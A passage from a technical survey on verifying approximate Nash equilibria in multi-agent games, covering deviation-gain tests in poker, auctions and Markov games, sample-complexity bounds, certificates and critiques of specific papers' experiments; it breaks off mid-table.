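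Against Hyperborean 2013, LBR won 41% less with 56 bet sizes than when it could only fold or call. Timbers and colleagues call this kind of result counter-intuitive. Even more oddly, the last row shows that forbidding bets in the first two rounds raised LBR's winnings against every program, eightfold against Hyperborean 2013.

Neither result could occur with exact search. A larger set Φᵢ′ that contains Φᵢ also contains the best strategy in Φᵢ, so the maximum over Φᵢ′ is at least as high as the maximum over Φᵢ.

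LBR uses estimates that assume nobody bets again instead of computing that maximum, and these estimates can be wrong. Suppose checking is worth 4 and LBR estimates it correctly, while a bet is worth 3 but LBR estimates it at 5. LBR then bets and earns 3, although it would have checked and earned 4 if the bet had not been available.

Lisý and Bowling explain that LBR bets heavily too early, before later cards and actions have given it more information, or makes the opponent fold before the pot has grown. The effect is clearest against an opponent who always calls. LBR bets everything as soon as its chance of winning passes one half, even though later cards may turn the hand against it. It won 34 big blinds per hand this way, out of a possible 50, but won 49 when it had to wait until the third round to bet.

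A tester with an approximate search can therefore try several lists of actions and keep the strategy with the largest gain, measured on fresh episodes. Any strategy found with a short list is also legal with the full list, so its gain still counts against the candidate.

### What the deviator can remember, observe and represent

In the ten-round prisoner's dilemma, two agents who cooperate until either defects have a deviation gain of 2, which comes from defecting only in the last round. A learner that sees the previous round's moves but not the round number can't tell when it has reached the last round. It can only defect with some fixed probability after each round of mutual cooperation, so its first defection is more likely to come in any given early round than in the last. Since defecting first in round 1 loses 16 and defecting first in round 10 gains only 2, its best choice is never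 to defect. A perfect search over such strategies therefore finds a gain of 0, and the pair passes at a tolerance of 1.

A search that ignores an observation can miss a gain in the same way. Suppose a navigation service recommends road A or road B to a driver, each half the time, depending on where it sends the other drivers. Following the advice is worth 1 and taking the other road is worth 0. A shortcut is worth 2 when the advice is A and −2 when it is B. Always taking the shortcut averages 0, and always taking the same road averages ½, so no deviation that ignores the advice beats following it. But a driver who takes the shortcut when the advice is A and follows the advice when it is B averages 1½, a gain of ½.

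Game theorists call the weaker standard a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which no agent gains by committing to one action regardless of the recommendation. The stronger standard, a correlated equilibrium, also requires that no agent gain by basing its deviation on the recommendation. The driver's situation can meet the weaker standard but violates the stronger one.

The learner's network also limits which strategies it can play. In a first-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. Suppose a bidder's value for the item is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and its only rival always bids 0.5. The candidate strategy always bids 0, so it earns nothing. A best response bids just above 0.5 whenever the item is worth more than that, and earns almost 0.125 on average.

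Suppose the learner's network has a single weight, so the learner can only bid a fixed fraction of its value. The best fraction is about 0.69, which earns about 0.074. It overpays when the value is high and loses when the value is moderate. With a tolerance of 0.1, the check would pass a profile that is not an approximate equilibrium at that tolerance, even if this network were trained perfectly. A larger network could represent the better strategy, although training might still not find it.

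### Changes at a single step

Some methods cover only changes to one action at a time. *Phi-Actor-Critic* (2026), a method for training several agents together, estimates how much an agent could gain by changing its current action and then continuing as before. The paper describes this estimate as a local approximation to the incentive to deviate over a whole episode.

*The Weak Negotiation Function* (2026) calls a profile a very weak Nash equilibrium if no agent gains by changing what it does in a single situation, and a weak Nash equilibrium if no agent gains by changing what it does in finitely many situations. In a game with finitely many situations, every deviation changes only finitely many of an agent's choices, so a weak Nash equilibrium is an ordinary Nash equilibrium, but a very weak one can still be far from an ordinary equilibrium.

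Against the partner with a secret pattern, agent i gains 17 points over always defecting if it opens with the sequence that wins the partner's cooperation (cooperate, defect, cooperate, cooperate, defect). A search that tries only single changes to always defecting misses this gain, because the sequence requires three cooperations and any one of them alone loses a point.

The tester can fix this by checking single changes in every situation, including those the candidate never reaches. For example, once agent i has played cooperate, defect, cooperate, cooperating once more completes the pattern and gains 19. If no single change gains anything in any situation, no deviation made of several changes does either. But if each single change can gain up to ε, a deviation over ten rounds can gain up to 10ε. To certify a total gain of at most 0.05, the tester would then need a bound of 0.005 at each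 step.

### Agents who deviate together

Both tests described so far let one agent deviate at a time. Suppose two firms each choose between an old and a new communications standard, and their products work together only if they choose the same one:

| | Second chooses old | Second chooses new |
|---|---|---|
| **First chooses old** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **First chooses new** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

If both firms use the old standard, one that switches alone loses 1, so the profile is a Nash equilibrium with a deviation gain of zero. If they switch together, each gains 1.

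A strong Nash equilibrium excludes this. *Strengthening Nash Equilibria* (2023) defines it as a profile in which no group of agents can change strategies together so that every member strictly gains. In symbols, for every group S and every joint strategy τ of its members, at least one member i has

uᵢ(τ, π₋ₛ) ≤ uᵢ(π)

where π₋ₛ is what the agents outside the group do. Adding ε to the right side gives the approximate version. *The Computational Complexity of Variational Inequalities and Applications in Game Theory* (2024) also describes t-strong equilibria, which only have to withstand groups of up to t agents. With t = 1 this is the ordinary Nash equilibrium. A t-resilient equilibrium is stricter and rules out joint changes that benefit even one member, which matters if that member can compensate the others.

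A strong Nash equilibrium may not exist. In the ten-round dilemma, for example, every Nash equilibrium leads to defection in all ten rounds, and both agents would gain by switching to cooperation together. *Strengthening Nash Equilibria* studies a weaker requirement, the semi-strong equilibrium, which counts a joint deviation only if no member would then want to deviate from it. Two agents who always defect meet this requirement, because each would have a reason to break any agreement to cooperate. Two firms that both use the old standard fail it, because once they had switched together, neither would want to leave the new standard.

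To look for joint deviations, a tester can freeze everyone outside a group and train its members as a single learner to maximise their average gain. If that average could be shown never to exceed ε, no joint change would gain more than ε for every member. A higher average is inconclusive, because one member may be gaining at another's expense. The number of groups also grows quickly with the number of agents. Ten agents form 45 pairs and 1,013 groups of two or more. Xu and colleagues retrained one electricity generator at a time, so they didn't test whether two generators could profit by raising prices together.

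### Testing the strategy that will run

A small change in how an agent turns its calculations into actions can also invalidate a check. *PokaiTrainer* (Yu, 2026) presents an agent for the official doubles format of competitive Pokémon, in which both players choose their actions simultaneously. At each decision, the agent builds a limited model of the next few turns and computes a near-equilibrium mix of actions. It can then draw from the full mix, always take the most likely action, or draw from a sharpened mix, made by squaring the probabilities and rescaling them. Sharpening turns a 60–40 choice into about 69–31.

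Yu measured how much a best response gains against each version, with payoffs from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. One measurement used the agent's models from 96 self-play games. For another, a local best response played 256 full games against each version:

| How the agent chooses | Gain per decision inside the model | Gain per decision in full games, as valued by the model | Opponent's win rate |
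|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely action | 0.117 | 0.097 | 77.7% |
| Sharpened mix | 0.032 | 0.027 | 52.3% |
| Full mix | 0.0004 | 0.0003 | 49.6% |

All three versions use the same calculation, but an opponent who knows the agent's strategy can predict its most likely action and prepare for it. The result for the full mix therefore doesn't apply to the other two. Yu used the most likely action to compare versions of the agent and used the sharpened mix against people online, so human opponents did not face the full mix, which had the gain near zero.

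Even for the full mix, the 0.0004 covers only deviations inside the model. To save time, the model includes at most 16 combinations of opposing actions at the current decision, drops unlikely outcomes and uses a neural network to value later positions. In the online games, the opponent's actual combination was among these on only 64% of the turns where Yu could check. Yu says the measurement doesn't bound what the model leaves out. The opponent in the full games was similarly limited, since it chose its own actions only on turns for which the agent had solved a model. Otherwise it copied the agent, for example when picking four of its six Pokémon before the battle.

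In the model, the opponent knows the agent's hidden reserves, so the responder may exploit information that a real opponent lacks. This advantage makes the low gain for the full mix more reassuring within the model, but it also means that the gains in the other rows aren't strict lower bounds for real play.

The test still exposed a weakness that head-to-head matches did not. Yu replaced the equilibrium calculation with a search method that doesn't compute equilibria, and the new agent played almost evenly with the original over 2,048 games. But the local best response won 83.6% of its games against the new agent's mix, compared with 49.6% against the original's.

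### Gains before and after a bidder learns its value

Auctions allow infinitely many deviations, since a bid can be any amount and a strategy assigns a bid to every possible value of the item. *Verifying Approximate Equilibrium in Auctions* (Pieroth and Sandholm, 2024) shows how to check a finite number of deviations and bound the gain from any other.

They distinguish two kinds of gain. Let βᵢ(v) be the bid that bidder i's strategy specifies for value v, and let Uᵢ(v, b) be its expected profit from bidding b, averaged over the rivals' values. The ex interim gain is what the bidder can add once it knows its value:

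gᵢ(v) = max over b of Uᵢ(v, b) − Uᵢ(v, βᵢ(v))

The ex ante gain is the most bidder i can gain on average by changing its whole strategy before learning its value. Since the bidder can plan a separate bid for each value, this gain is the average of gᵢ(v) over all values. It corresponds to the deviation gain used in earlier sections. An ex interim check requires gᵢ(v) ≤ ε for every v, so it is at least as strict as an ex ante check with the same ε.

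Suppose two bidders have values drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. If each bids half its value, the profile is an exact equilibrium. Now change the first bidder's strategy so that it bids 0 whenever its value exceeds 0.95. When its value is 1, bidding 0.5 instead would raise its expected payoff from 0 to 0.5, so its ex interim gain at that value is 0.5. Values above 0.95 occur only 5% of the time, so its ex ante gain is about 0.024. At a tolerance of 0.05, the first bidder's strategy passes the ex ante check but fails the ex interim one.

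### A finite grid of bids

For auctions in which bidders' values are independent, the method works as follows:

1. Draw N sets of values for the rivals and convert them into bids with the rivals' strategies.
2. Choose a grid of values and bids, so that every possible value or bid lies within a distance w of a grid point.
3. For every value and alternative bid on the grid, calculate the average profit over the N samples and subtract the average profit from the candidate's bid.
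4. Take the largest difference.

The program tries every combination on the grid, so it has no learner that could stop too early. The remaining error comes from sampling and from skipping everything between grid points.

The second error is hard to bound because profits jump when a bid overtakes a rival's. Suppose the item is worth 0.9 to a bidder and the rival always bids 0.52. A bid of 0.50 earns nothing, while 0.53 earns 0.37. On a grid with steps of 0.1, the best bid is 0.6, which earns 0.3 out of a possible 0.38.

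In this simple case, rounding a bid up to the next grid point costs at most one step, because the higher bid wins whenever the lower one does. That argument doesn't hold for auctions of several items, where a higher bid may change which items the bidder wins. The grid of values is also a problem, because the candidate's own bid may beat a rival's at one value and lose at another nearby.

Pieroth and Sandholm handle all these cases with a condition called dispersion, which requires the jumps to be spread out. For each of the N samples, the profit from a bid is a function of that bid, with a jump where the bid overtakes the highest rival bid. Let J(x) be the largest number of samples whose jumps fall in any interval of width x. If profits lie between −1 and 1 and change at a rate of at most L between jumps, then moving a bid by x changes the average profit by at most

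D(x) = (1 − J(x)/N) · L · x + 2 · J(x)/N

Samples without a jump contribute the first term. Each sample with a jump can change by at most 2, which gives the second term. In a first-price auction, L is 1 because raising a winning bid by one cent lowers the winner's payoff by one cent.

If the candidate's strategy changes its bid by at most ℓ times any change in value, the full bound has the form

true ex interim gain ≤ largest gain on the grid + sampling error + 3D(w) + D(ℓw)

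The bound holds for all values at once, with high probability over the samples. The three D(w) terms account for the error from moving the value to the grid in both profits being compared and from moving the alternative bid to the grid. The last term accounts for the resulting change in the candidate's own bid. The sampling error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√N.

### When the bids are spread out enough

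Pieroth and Sandholm prove that J(w) is small if two assumptions hold. The probability density of the rivals' values must stay below some number κ, so that the values don't cluster. The rivals' strategies must also be smooth and neither too steep nor too flat, because a flat strategy turns many different values into nearly the same bid. Bidding half one's value halves the range of bids and doubles their density, which is harmless, but bidding the square of one's value can make the density of bids unbounded near zero.

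These assumptions exclude some realistic strategies. If the seller sets a minimum price, or bidders have limited budgets, all bidders whose values fall within some range may submit the same bid. The assumptions are sufficient but not necessary. Pieroth and Sandholm give an example of a strategy that violates the slope condition but still has a bounded bid density.

The proved bound on J is also conservative. In one example, two bidders have values uniform from 0 to 1 and each bids half their value, which is an exact equilibrium. With a million samples, w = 0.001 and a 1% chance allowed for the dispersion condition to fail, the formula gives J(w) ≈ 20,500, and the grid error 3D(w) + D(ℓw) is about 0.165. A bidder's average profit in this auction is 1/6, so the bound would be nearly useless.

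About nine tenths of that J is an allowance for unlucky samples. A tester who has the sampled bids can count the jumps directly. The fullest interval would typically hold about 2,200 jumps, which reduces the grid error to about 0.02.

Some auction platforms accept only certain bids, such as whole cents, so a grid of exactly those bids includes every legal alternative. For designers choosing the grid's spacing, *Equilibrium Computation in First-Price Auctions with Correlated Priors* (2025) shows that equilibria computed on a grid approximate those of the continuous auction well when the spacing is below 1/n², where n is the number of bidders. With ten bidders and bids from 0 to 1, the spacing must be below 0.01. The result assumes that the density of values stays between fixed upper and lower limits.

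### Values that carry information about rivals

When companies bid for an oil field, a company whose survey looks promising should expect its rivals' surveys to look promising too. The distribution of rival bids therefore depends on the bidder's own survey result, and a tester will almost never draw two samples with exactly the same result.

Pieroth and Sandholm divide each bidder's observations into segments, pool the samples within each segment and search for one best bid per segment. This restricts the deviator again, since a real bidder could vary its bid within a segment. The bound therefore includes a term, τ, which measures how much the distribution of the rivals' information and the bidder's own value changes within the segment. Narrower segments reduce τ but contain fewer samples. The guarantee is only ex ante, so a few segments with poor bounds weaken it little if they are rarely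 reached.

Balcan, Sandholm and Vitercik published an earlier guarantee of this kind, an ex ante result for dependent values, in 2019. They withdrew it after Pieroth and Sandholm pointed out that it left out deviations in which a bidder's strategy depends on its value.

The method becomes impractical when bidders can bid on combinations of items. Ten items form 1,023 bundles, so a grid with just two bids per bundle would contain 2¹⁰²³ alternatives. The error bounds also grow exponentially with the number of items. Pieroth and Sandholm suggest that auctions with more structure, such as those where items are substitutes, might allow bounds that grow more slowly.

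## Guarantees from a finite number of samples

Pieroth and Sandholm can bound the gain from every deviation in an auction because a grid of bids approximates all the bids between its points. A Markov game has too many strategies to list, but their payoffs all depend on the same transition probabilities, the chances of moving from one state to the next. A tester who estimates those probabilities accurately enough can calculate the payoff of every strategy to within a small error, even if nobody has tried it.

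Suppose a car at a junction succeeds half the time if it waits, as the candidate profile requires, and with an unknown probability if it enters. The tester makes it enter 1,000 times, and it succeeds 520 times. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, the true probability is within √(ln(2/0.05) / 2,000) ≈ 0.043 of 0.52 with 95% confidence. Entering therefore gains at most 0.52 + 0.043 − 0.5 = 0.063, so the profile passes at a tolerance of 0.1. An upper bound like this on the deviation gain is called a certificate, and a learned deviator can't provide one.

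With more states and steps, the tester needs a bound like this for every transition and must calculate how the errors add up over an episode. If the total error is small enough, the tester can solve the estimated game exactly.

### Sampling every state

Jothimurugan and colleagues estimate the transition probabilities with a program called BFS-Estimate. BFS stands for breadth-first search, which handles states in the order it discovers them:

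1. Put the initial state in a queue.
2. Take the next state s from the queue. For each joint action a (one action per agent), start the simulator in s, play a and record the next state. Do this K times.
3. Add any newly discovered states to the queue.
4. Estimate the probability of moving from s to s′ under a as the share of the K samples that ended in s′.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the queue is empty.

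Because the program tries every joint action, it also finds states that the candidate never visits but a deviator might. Step 2 needs a simulator that can restart from any state already seen. Software that can save and reload its state allows this, but a physical robot or a live market does not.

The proof that this works starts with a single transition. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that an estimate from K samples is off by more than e is at most 2exp(−2Ke²). There are at most |S|²|A| transitions, where |S| is the number of states and |A| the number of joint actions, so the chance that any estimate is off by more than e is at most

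2|S|²|A| · exp(−2Ke²)

Setting this equal to an allowed failure probability p gives K = ln(2|S|²|A|/p) / (2e²).

The next step is to find how small e must be. The game between a deviator and the coalition that punishes it has at most 2|S||M||Q| states, where |M| and |Q| count the candidate's memory states and the stages of progress on the deviator's task. The errors at one step therefore sum to at most 2|S||M||Q|e. Each step's error can change the reward still to come by at most H, the number of steps, and there are H steps. So no strategy's payoff is off by more than 2|S||M||Q|H²e. Keeping this below the precision δ requires e = δ / (2|S||M||Q|H²), and therefore

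K = (2|S|²|M|²|Q|²H⁴ / δ²) · ln(2|S|²|A|/p)

With this many samples, there is a probability of at least 1 − p that the estimated payoff is within δ of the true payoff for every pair of strategies for the deviator and the coalition. The bound holds for all agents and all candidates at once, so the tester can check a thousand candidates against the same estimate without increasing the risk of error. It also covers states that the samples miss, because their true probability is then at most e. However, the tester needs an upper limit on |S| in advance, since K depends on it.

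The failure probability p bounds how often the sampling procedure produces an error larger than δ, not the probability that a particular profile fails to be an equilibrium. With p = 0.05, the error exceeds δ in at most one use of the procedure in 20.

### Why the rule subtracts δ

Let D̃ⱼ be the most agent j can earn by deviating in the estimated game, when the others punish it as harshly as they can. VerifyNash accepts the candidate if, for every agent j,

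D̃ⱼ ≤ uⱼ(π) + ε − δ

where uⱼ(π) is j's payoff under the candidate. The punishments that VerifyNash returns are the best ones in the estimated game and may work slightly less well in the real one. Against them, j can really earn up to D̃ⱼ + δ. Subtracting δ in the rule keeps this at or below uⱼ(π) + ε, so an accepted profile is an ε-Nash equilibrium.

Jothimurugan and colleagues set ε = 0.06 and δ = 0.01, so a candidate passes if its estimated gain is at most 0.05. If the error bound holds, the estimate can be off by 0.01 in either direction:

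| True gain under the harshest punishment | Result |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.04 | Passes |
| Between 0.04 and 0.06 | May pass or fail |
| Above 0.06 | Fails |

A pass therefore guarantees that the candidate meets the tolerance, but VerifyNash may also reject a candidate that meets it, such as one with a true gain of 0.045.

If the estimated gain is above 0.07, the true gain is above 0.06 and no punishments can make the candidate an equilibrium at that tolerance. A rejection is inconclusive only when the estimate is between 0.05 and 0.07. VerifyNash returns the same answer in both cases, but a tester could easily report them separately.

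All of this assumes that the punishers can coordinate their random choices. If they have to randomize separately, the deviator may gain more than VerifyNash calculates, so a pass is no longer guaranteed to be correct. An estimate above 0.07 still rules the candidate out.

### The candidate's own payoff

The proof treats uⱼ(π) as known exactly. When the transition probabilities are unknown, this payoff must also be estimated from samples, and Jothimurugan and colleagues estimate it by simulation when they rank their candidates. Their guarantee doesn't cover the error in that estimate. If a simulation puts an agent's payoff at 0.53 when it is really 0.50, passing the check guarantees only that the agent gains at most 0.09 by deviating.

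The error is also more likely to be in the unsafe direction, because the search tries candidates in decreasing order of estimated average payoff, which favors those whose simulated payoffs were high by chance. A tester who picks the best of several learned deviators introduces the same selection bias, and fresh episodes again remove it.

For four agents, about 22,000 fresh episodes are enough to ensure, with 95% confidence, that no agent's estimated payoff is more than 0.01 too high. The tester then subtracts another 0.01 in the acceptance rule. If the tester checks several candidates, it has to split the 5% chance of error among them.

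Alternatively, the tester can calculate the candidate's payoff in the estimated game, where the existing error bound covers it. Both sides of the comparison may then be off by δ, so the rule has to subtract 2δ from ε. This takes no new samples, but with ε = 0.06 and δ = 0.01, only candidates with a gain of at most 0.02 are sure to pass.

### How many samples the formula requires

As an example, a small environment might have 100 states, 8 joint actions and 10 steps, with a candidate that has 2 memory states and a task that has 3 stages of progress. For δ = 0.01 and p = 0.05, every transition probability must be accurate to within 0.01/120,000, or about 8.3 × 10⁻⁸. The formula gives K ≈ 1.08 × 10¹⁵ samples for each state and joint action, or 8.6 × 10¹⁷ in total. Collecting them at a million samples a second would take about 27,000 years.

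In their experiments, Jothimurugan and colleagues set K to 1,000 instead of using the formula. In the example above, 1,000 samples give δ ≈ 10,000, which guarantees nothing about a payoff between 0 and 1. The bound is also uninformative for the smallest of their intersection tasks. Its three cars start three, three and two steps from their destinations, so there are 4 × 4 × 3 = 48 combinations of positions, and an episode needs at least three steps. Even if |M| and |Q| are both 1, their lowest possible value, δ is about 70.

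The theorem proves that the method is sound with enough samples, but the experiments used 1,000, far fewer than the proof requires. The theorem therefore doesn't certify the profiles in the experiments. The evidence that those profiles are approximate equilibria comes from the separate frozen-opponent test, in which Q-learning found only small gains.

The estimates may still have been good. The only randomness in the intersection tasks is that a car trying to move stays in place 5% of the time. With 1,000 samples, the standard error in estimating that 5% chance is 0.7 percentage points. The formula has to hold for any environment with the same number of states, so it doesn't take this simplicity into account.

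The bound is also looser than it needs to be. It counts separate errors for every combination of memory and task progress, although memory and task progress change by fixed rules and add no randomness. It also assumes an error at one step can change the later reward by up to H, although the payoff is a probability of success and can't change by more than 1.

A tighter argument considers the error in the probability of any set of next states. If this is at most t for every state and joint action, no strategy's payoff is off by more than Ht. With k possible next states there are 2ᵏ sets, and applying Hoeffding's inequality to all of them gives

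K = (H² / 2δ²) · [k ln 2 + ln(|S||A|/p)]

In the example, if any of the 100 states can be the next state, this is about 40 million samples for each state and joint action, or nine hours in total at the same speed. With 1,000 samples, the tighter formula gives δ ≈ 2, which is still too large to guarantee anything.

In both formulas the cost grows with 1/δ². (One summary of the total cost in the paper has 1/δ, but the proof needs the square.) The table shows the samples needed for each state and joint action in the example:

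| Precision δ | Largest gain sure to pass at ε = 0.06 | K, original formula | K, tighter formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.02 | 2.7 × 10¹⁴ | 10 million |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 40 million |
| 0.005 | 0.05 | 4.3 × 10¹⁵ | 160 million |
| 0.001 | 0.058 | 1.1 × 10¹⁷ | 4 billion |

Reducing δ from 0.01 to 0.001 takes 100 times as many samples and helps only candidates with gains between 0.04 and 0.058. Increasing the confidence takes far fewer extra samples, because p appears only inside the logarithm. Reducing p from 0.05 to 0.0005 raises the original K by 31%.

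The number of samples needed depends most on the number of states, |S|. Under the original formula, the total grows with |S|³, and each added agent multiplies |S|. Ten cars with four possible positions each have about a million combinations of positions, with 1,024 joint actions in each.

### Self-play with upper and lower estimates

BFS-Estimate uses as many samples on a state that hardly affects the outcome as on one that decides the game. Some self-play algorithms take more samples from the states that play tends to reach, and they don't need to restart the simulator from chosen states.

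One of these is VI-ULCB, which Bai and Jin designed for two-player zero-sum Markov games. It keeps an upper and a lower estimate of the total reward that follows each pair of actions in each state. The upper estimate starts at H, the maximum total reward over H steps, and the lower one at 0. Before each episode, the algorithm recalculates both from the last step backwards, using the transitions it has seen so far. It adds an allowance for error to the upper estimate and subtracts it from the lower one. The allowance is proportional to 1/√t, where t is the number of times the players have tried that pair of actions in that state.

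The player maximizing the reward uses the upper estimates as its payoffs, and the player minimizing it uses the lower ones. Both are therefore optimistic about actions they have little data on, which encourages them to explore.

With high probability, in every episode, the upper estimate is at least the reward that a best response could earn against the minimizing player's current strategy, and the lower estimate is at most the reward that the maximizing player's current strategy guarantees. The gap between the two estimates at the start of the game is therefore an upper bound on the sum of the players' deviation gains. If the estimates are 0.54 and 0.49, the gains sum to at most 0.05, and a tester with a tolerance of 0.05 can stop there, even if the worst case would have required more episodes. But the tester would first have to work out how large the allowance must be, because the proof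 specifies it only up to an unstated constant.

Bai and Jin point out that bounds on the equilibrium value alone aren't enough. If both players in rock-paper-scissors always choose rock, each earns 0, the value of the game, but either could gain 1 by switching to paper.

*Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play* (Bai, Jin and Yu, 2020) avoids VI-ULCB's hard equilibrium calculations by using a variant of Nash Q-learning, an older algorithm. Like VI-ULCB, the variant keeps tables of upper and lower estimates, but it chooses both players' actions from a coarse correlated equilibrium of the two tables, which linear programming can find quickly. The players' actions during training may therefore be correlated, so they don't directly form two separate strategies. A further procedure extracts a certified policy for each player from the estimates. The paper proves that this policy does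 nearly as well as an equilibrium strategy, even when the opponent plays the best response to it.

A second algorithm from the same paper, Nash V-learning, estimates the values of states instead of pairs of actions. The table compares how many episodes each method needs, leaving out constants and logarithms. S is the number of states, A and B are the numbers of actions available to the two players, and ε bounds the sum of their deviation gains. The last column uses S = 100, A = 2, B = 4, H = 10 and ε = 0.1, which is 1% of the highest possible reward.

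| Method | Episodes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| VI-ULCB | H⁴S²AB/ε² | 8 × 10¹⁰ |
| Exploring first, then solving | H⁵S²AB/ε² + H⁷S⁴AB/ε | 8 × 10¹⁶ |
| Optimistic Nash Q-learning | H⁵SAB/ε² | 8 × 10⁹ |
| Optimistic Nash V-learning | H⁶S(A + B)/ε² | 6 × 10¹⁰ |
| Lower limit for any method | H³S(A + B)/ε² | 6 × 10⁷ |

Nash V-learning has the best dependence on the number of actions, but its bound has an extra factor of H, so it is better only when both players have more than about H actions. That is unlikely in the punishment test, where the deviator has only two. Nine punishers with two actions each have 512 joint actions, so AB is 1,024 and A + B is 514. Depending on A + B instead of AB therefore roughly halves the number of episodes, which doesn't make up for the extra factor of H.

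In the punishment test, a tester would also have to run these algorithms separately for each agent and each candidate, because each combination is a different zero-sum game. BFS-Estimate uses more samples than necessary for any one game, but the tester can reuse a single estimate for all of them.

Bai and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, learning against an opponent with a fixed strategy is harder than learning while controlling both players, as these algorithms do. If the opponent's strategy is unknown and can depend on the history of play, finding a best response is as hard as learning parity with noise. In that problem, the learner sees random strings of bits, each labeled by whether the number of ones in certain secret positions is odd or even. Some labels are wrong, and the learner has to find the positions. Researchers believe no fast method exists.

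If the opponents' strategies need only a small memory, a tester can avoid this problem in the frozen-opponent test by using those strategies directly. The tester can add that memory to the state, then use BFS-Estimate and value iteration to bound the deviation gain without training a deviator.

### Leaving most of a game unexplored

When a game has too many states to visit, a tester may still be able to rule out profitable deviations in the unexplored parts. In *Small Nash Equilibrium Certificates in Very Large Games*, Brian Hu Zhang and Tuomas Sandholm (2020) replace each unexplored part with lower and upper limits on its payoffs. The deviation gain is at most the highest payoff a deviator could earn under the upper limits minus the lowest payoff the candidate could earn under the lower limits.

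For example, suppose an agent earns 0.70 under the candidate and has two alternatives. The tester has fully explored the first, which earns at most 0.60. The second leads to a region with a billion positions. No payoff there exceeds 1, and entering the region subtracts 0.28 from the payoff. A deviator can therefore earn at most 0.72, a gain of at most 0.02, so the tester can ignore the region. If entering subtracted only 0.10, the bound would be 0.20, and the tester would have to explore some of the region to lower it.

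The time needed to verify such a certificate grows only with the size of the explored part of the game. In two-player zero-sum games, standard equilibrium solvers can also find the best certificate for the part explored so far. The tester can therefore use a learned strategy to decide where to explore, and the guarantee holds even if that strategy is poor.

Zhang and Sandholm prove that some families of games with hidden information have no small certificates. For example, a player may have to randomize over many options, so all of them matter. But in their experiments, large and even infinite games often had very small certificates. Like BFS-Estimate, the method assumes that the tester can examine any position it chooses.

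### Certified goals and estimated stability

Adalat and colleagues certify what a fixed profile achieves but only estimate whether any agent can gain by leaving it, which is much harder to certify. Each agent in their eight tasks has a goal, such as reaching a target without colliding, and a required probability of achieving it.

For a fixed profile, each agent's chance of success is a single unknown number. Playing the profile for 1,000 fresh episodes after training gives an estimate of this number, and Hoeffding's inequality gives the margin of error. The margin is 0.043 for one agent, 0.047 for two agents at once and 0.050 for four, regardless of how many states the environment has. The result certifies that an agent meets its requirement if the lower end of the interval reaches the required probability, and that it fails if the upper end is below that probability. Otherwise, the result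 is inconclusive.

In the pursuit tasks, a guard either protects a target from intruders (classic) or tries to catch them (capture). The table gives averages over five training runs and lists the guard first for the pursuit tasks. The last column is the sum of the gains found in the frozen-opponent searches.

| Task | Required probabilities | Measured | Runs certified, out of 5 | Gains found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
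| Classic pursuit, 2 agents | 0.1, 0.75 | 0.979, 0.020 | 5, 0 | 0.000 |
| Capture pursuit, 2 agents | 0.3, 0.5 | 0.000, 1.000 | 0, 5 | 0.000 |
| Classic pursuit, 3 agents | 0.5, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.011, 0.975, 0.975 | 0, 5, 5 | 0.008 |
| Capture pursuit, 3 agents | 0.05, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.030, 0.969, 0.969 | 0, 5, 5 | 0.002 |
| Collecting one's own coins first | 0.4, 0.4 | 0.507, 0.503 | 5, 5 | 0.044 |
| Coordinating in a stag hunt | 0.9, 0.9 | 1.000, 1.000 | 5, 5 | 0.000 |
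| Harvesting apples safely | 0.8, 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.817, 0.608, 0.001, 0.005 | 3, 3, 0, 0 | 0.206 |
| Claiming territory first | 0.25, 0.2 | 0.923, 0.054 | 5, 1 | 0.031 |

Every agent met its requirement in all five runs only in the coin task and the stag hunt. Adalat and colleagues don't require this, since they aim to meet one chosen agent's requirement at an equilibrium. In the pursuit tasks the agents' goals conflict, so when one side has a high probability of meeting its goal, the other has a low one.

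The last column is much weaker evidence than the rest of the table. In the coin, harvest and territory tasks, each search trained the deviating agent for 1,536 steps, less than 1% of the roughly 200,000 used in the original training. A harvest episode can last 1,000 steps, so a search there may have covered only about one and a half episodes.

The measurements also used few episodes. In these three tasks, the deviator and the original strategy each played 32, so one extra success counts as a gain of 0.031. The territory score equals five extra successes across all five runs. Adalat and colleagues calculate a margin of error of about 0.52 for two agents and 0.56 for four, more than ten times their tolerance of 0.05. With two agents, about 3,500 episodes would reduce the margin to 0.05, but only for the deviator the search had found.

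In the two-agent capture task, the search clearly missed a profitable deviation. The guard never caught the intruder in the evaluation, and the search found no improvement. Yet Adalat and colleagues calculate that the guard's minimax probability of success is about 0.130, so a guard free to use any strategy can succeed at least that often whatever the intruder does. They use this number to show that the guard could succeed at most 18% of the time at any equilibrium with a tolerance of 0.05, so it cannot meet its requirement of 0.3 there.

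The same number shows that their profile is not such an equilibrium. The guard's true probability of success is at most 0.047 with 95% confidence, so it could gain at least 0.083. A strategy that succeeds 13% of the time would almost certainly succeed at least once in the 64 episodes they played, so bad luck in the measurement can't explain the result. The guard probably had the same problem as the learner that lost every chess game, because it receives a reward only when it catches the intruder.

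Adalat and colleagues also prove that the largest deviation gain under Nash Q-learning falls to zero in the limit of endless training. The proof assumes that the algorithm keeps updating every reachable state and joint action, and that small errors don't make the payoffs of its chosen equilibria jump. The theorem doesn't give the number of updates needed to bring the gain below 0.05, so it can't be used to certify a profile after a finite run. Nash Q-learning finished only the stag hunt and reached the 96-hour time limit on every other task.

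For the stag hunt, however, 1,000 evaluation episodes are enough to certify an approximate equilibrium. With 95% joint confidence, both agents succeed with probability at least 0.953. No strategy can succeed with probability above 1, so neither agent can gain more than 0.047 by deviating, and each run's profile is a certified equilibrium at a tolerance of 0.05. This method needs no search and no model of the environment, but it works only when every agent already earns nearly the highest possible payoff.

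## What a given tolerance allows

Even an exact bound on the deviation gain is of little use unless the tester knows the range of payoffs, how long the game lasts, and whether payoffs are totals, averages or discounted sums. For example, a gain of 0.06 is small if payoffs run from 0 to 100 but large if they run from 0 to 0.1.

### Payoff scales

*Computing Nash Equilibria* notes that multiplying every payoff by a positive number c multiplies every deviation gain by c. Adding a constant to every payoff leaves the gains unchanged. A tester therefore has to put the payoffs on a common scale, usually from 0 to 1, to compare tolerances between games.

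A single game can also have several natural scales. The table shows the deviation gains in the ten-round prisoner's dilemma for two unconditional cooperators, and for two agents who cooperate until either of them defects:

| Payoff measured as | Unconditional cooperators | Cooperators who punish defection |
|---|---|---|
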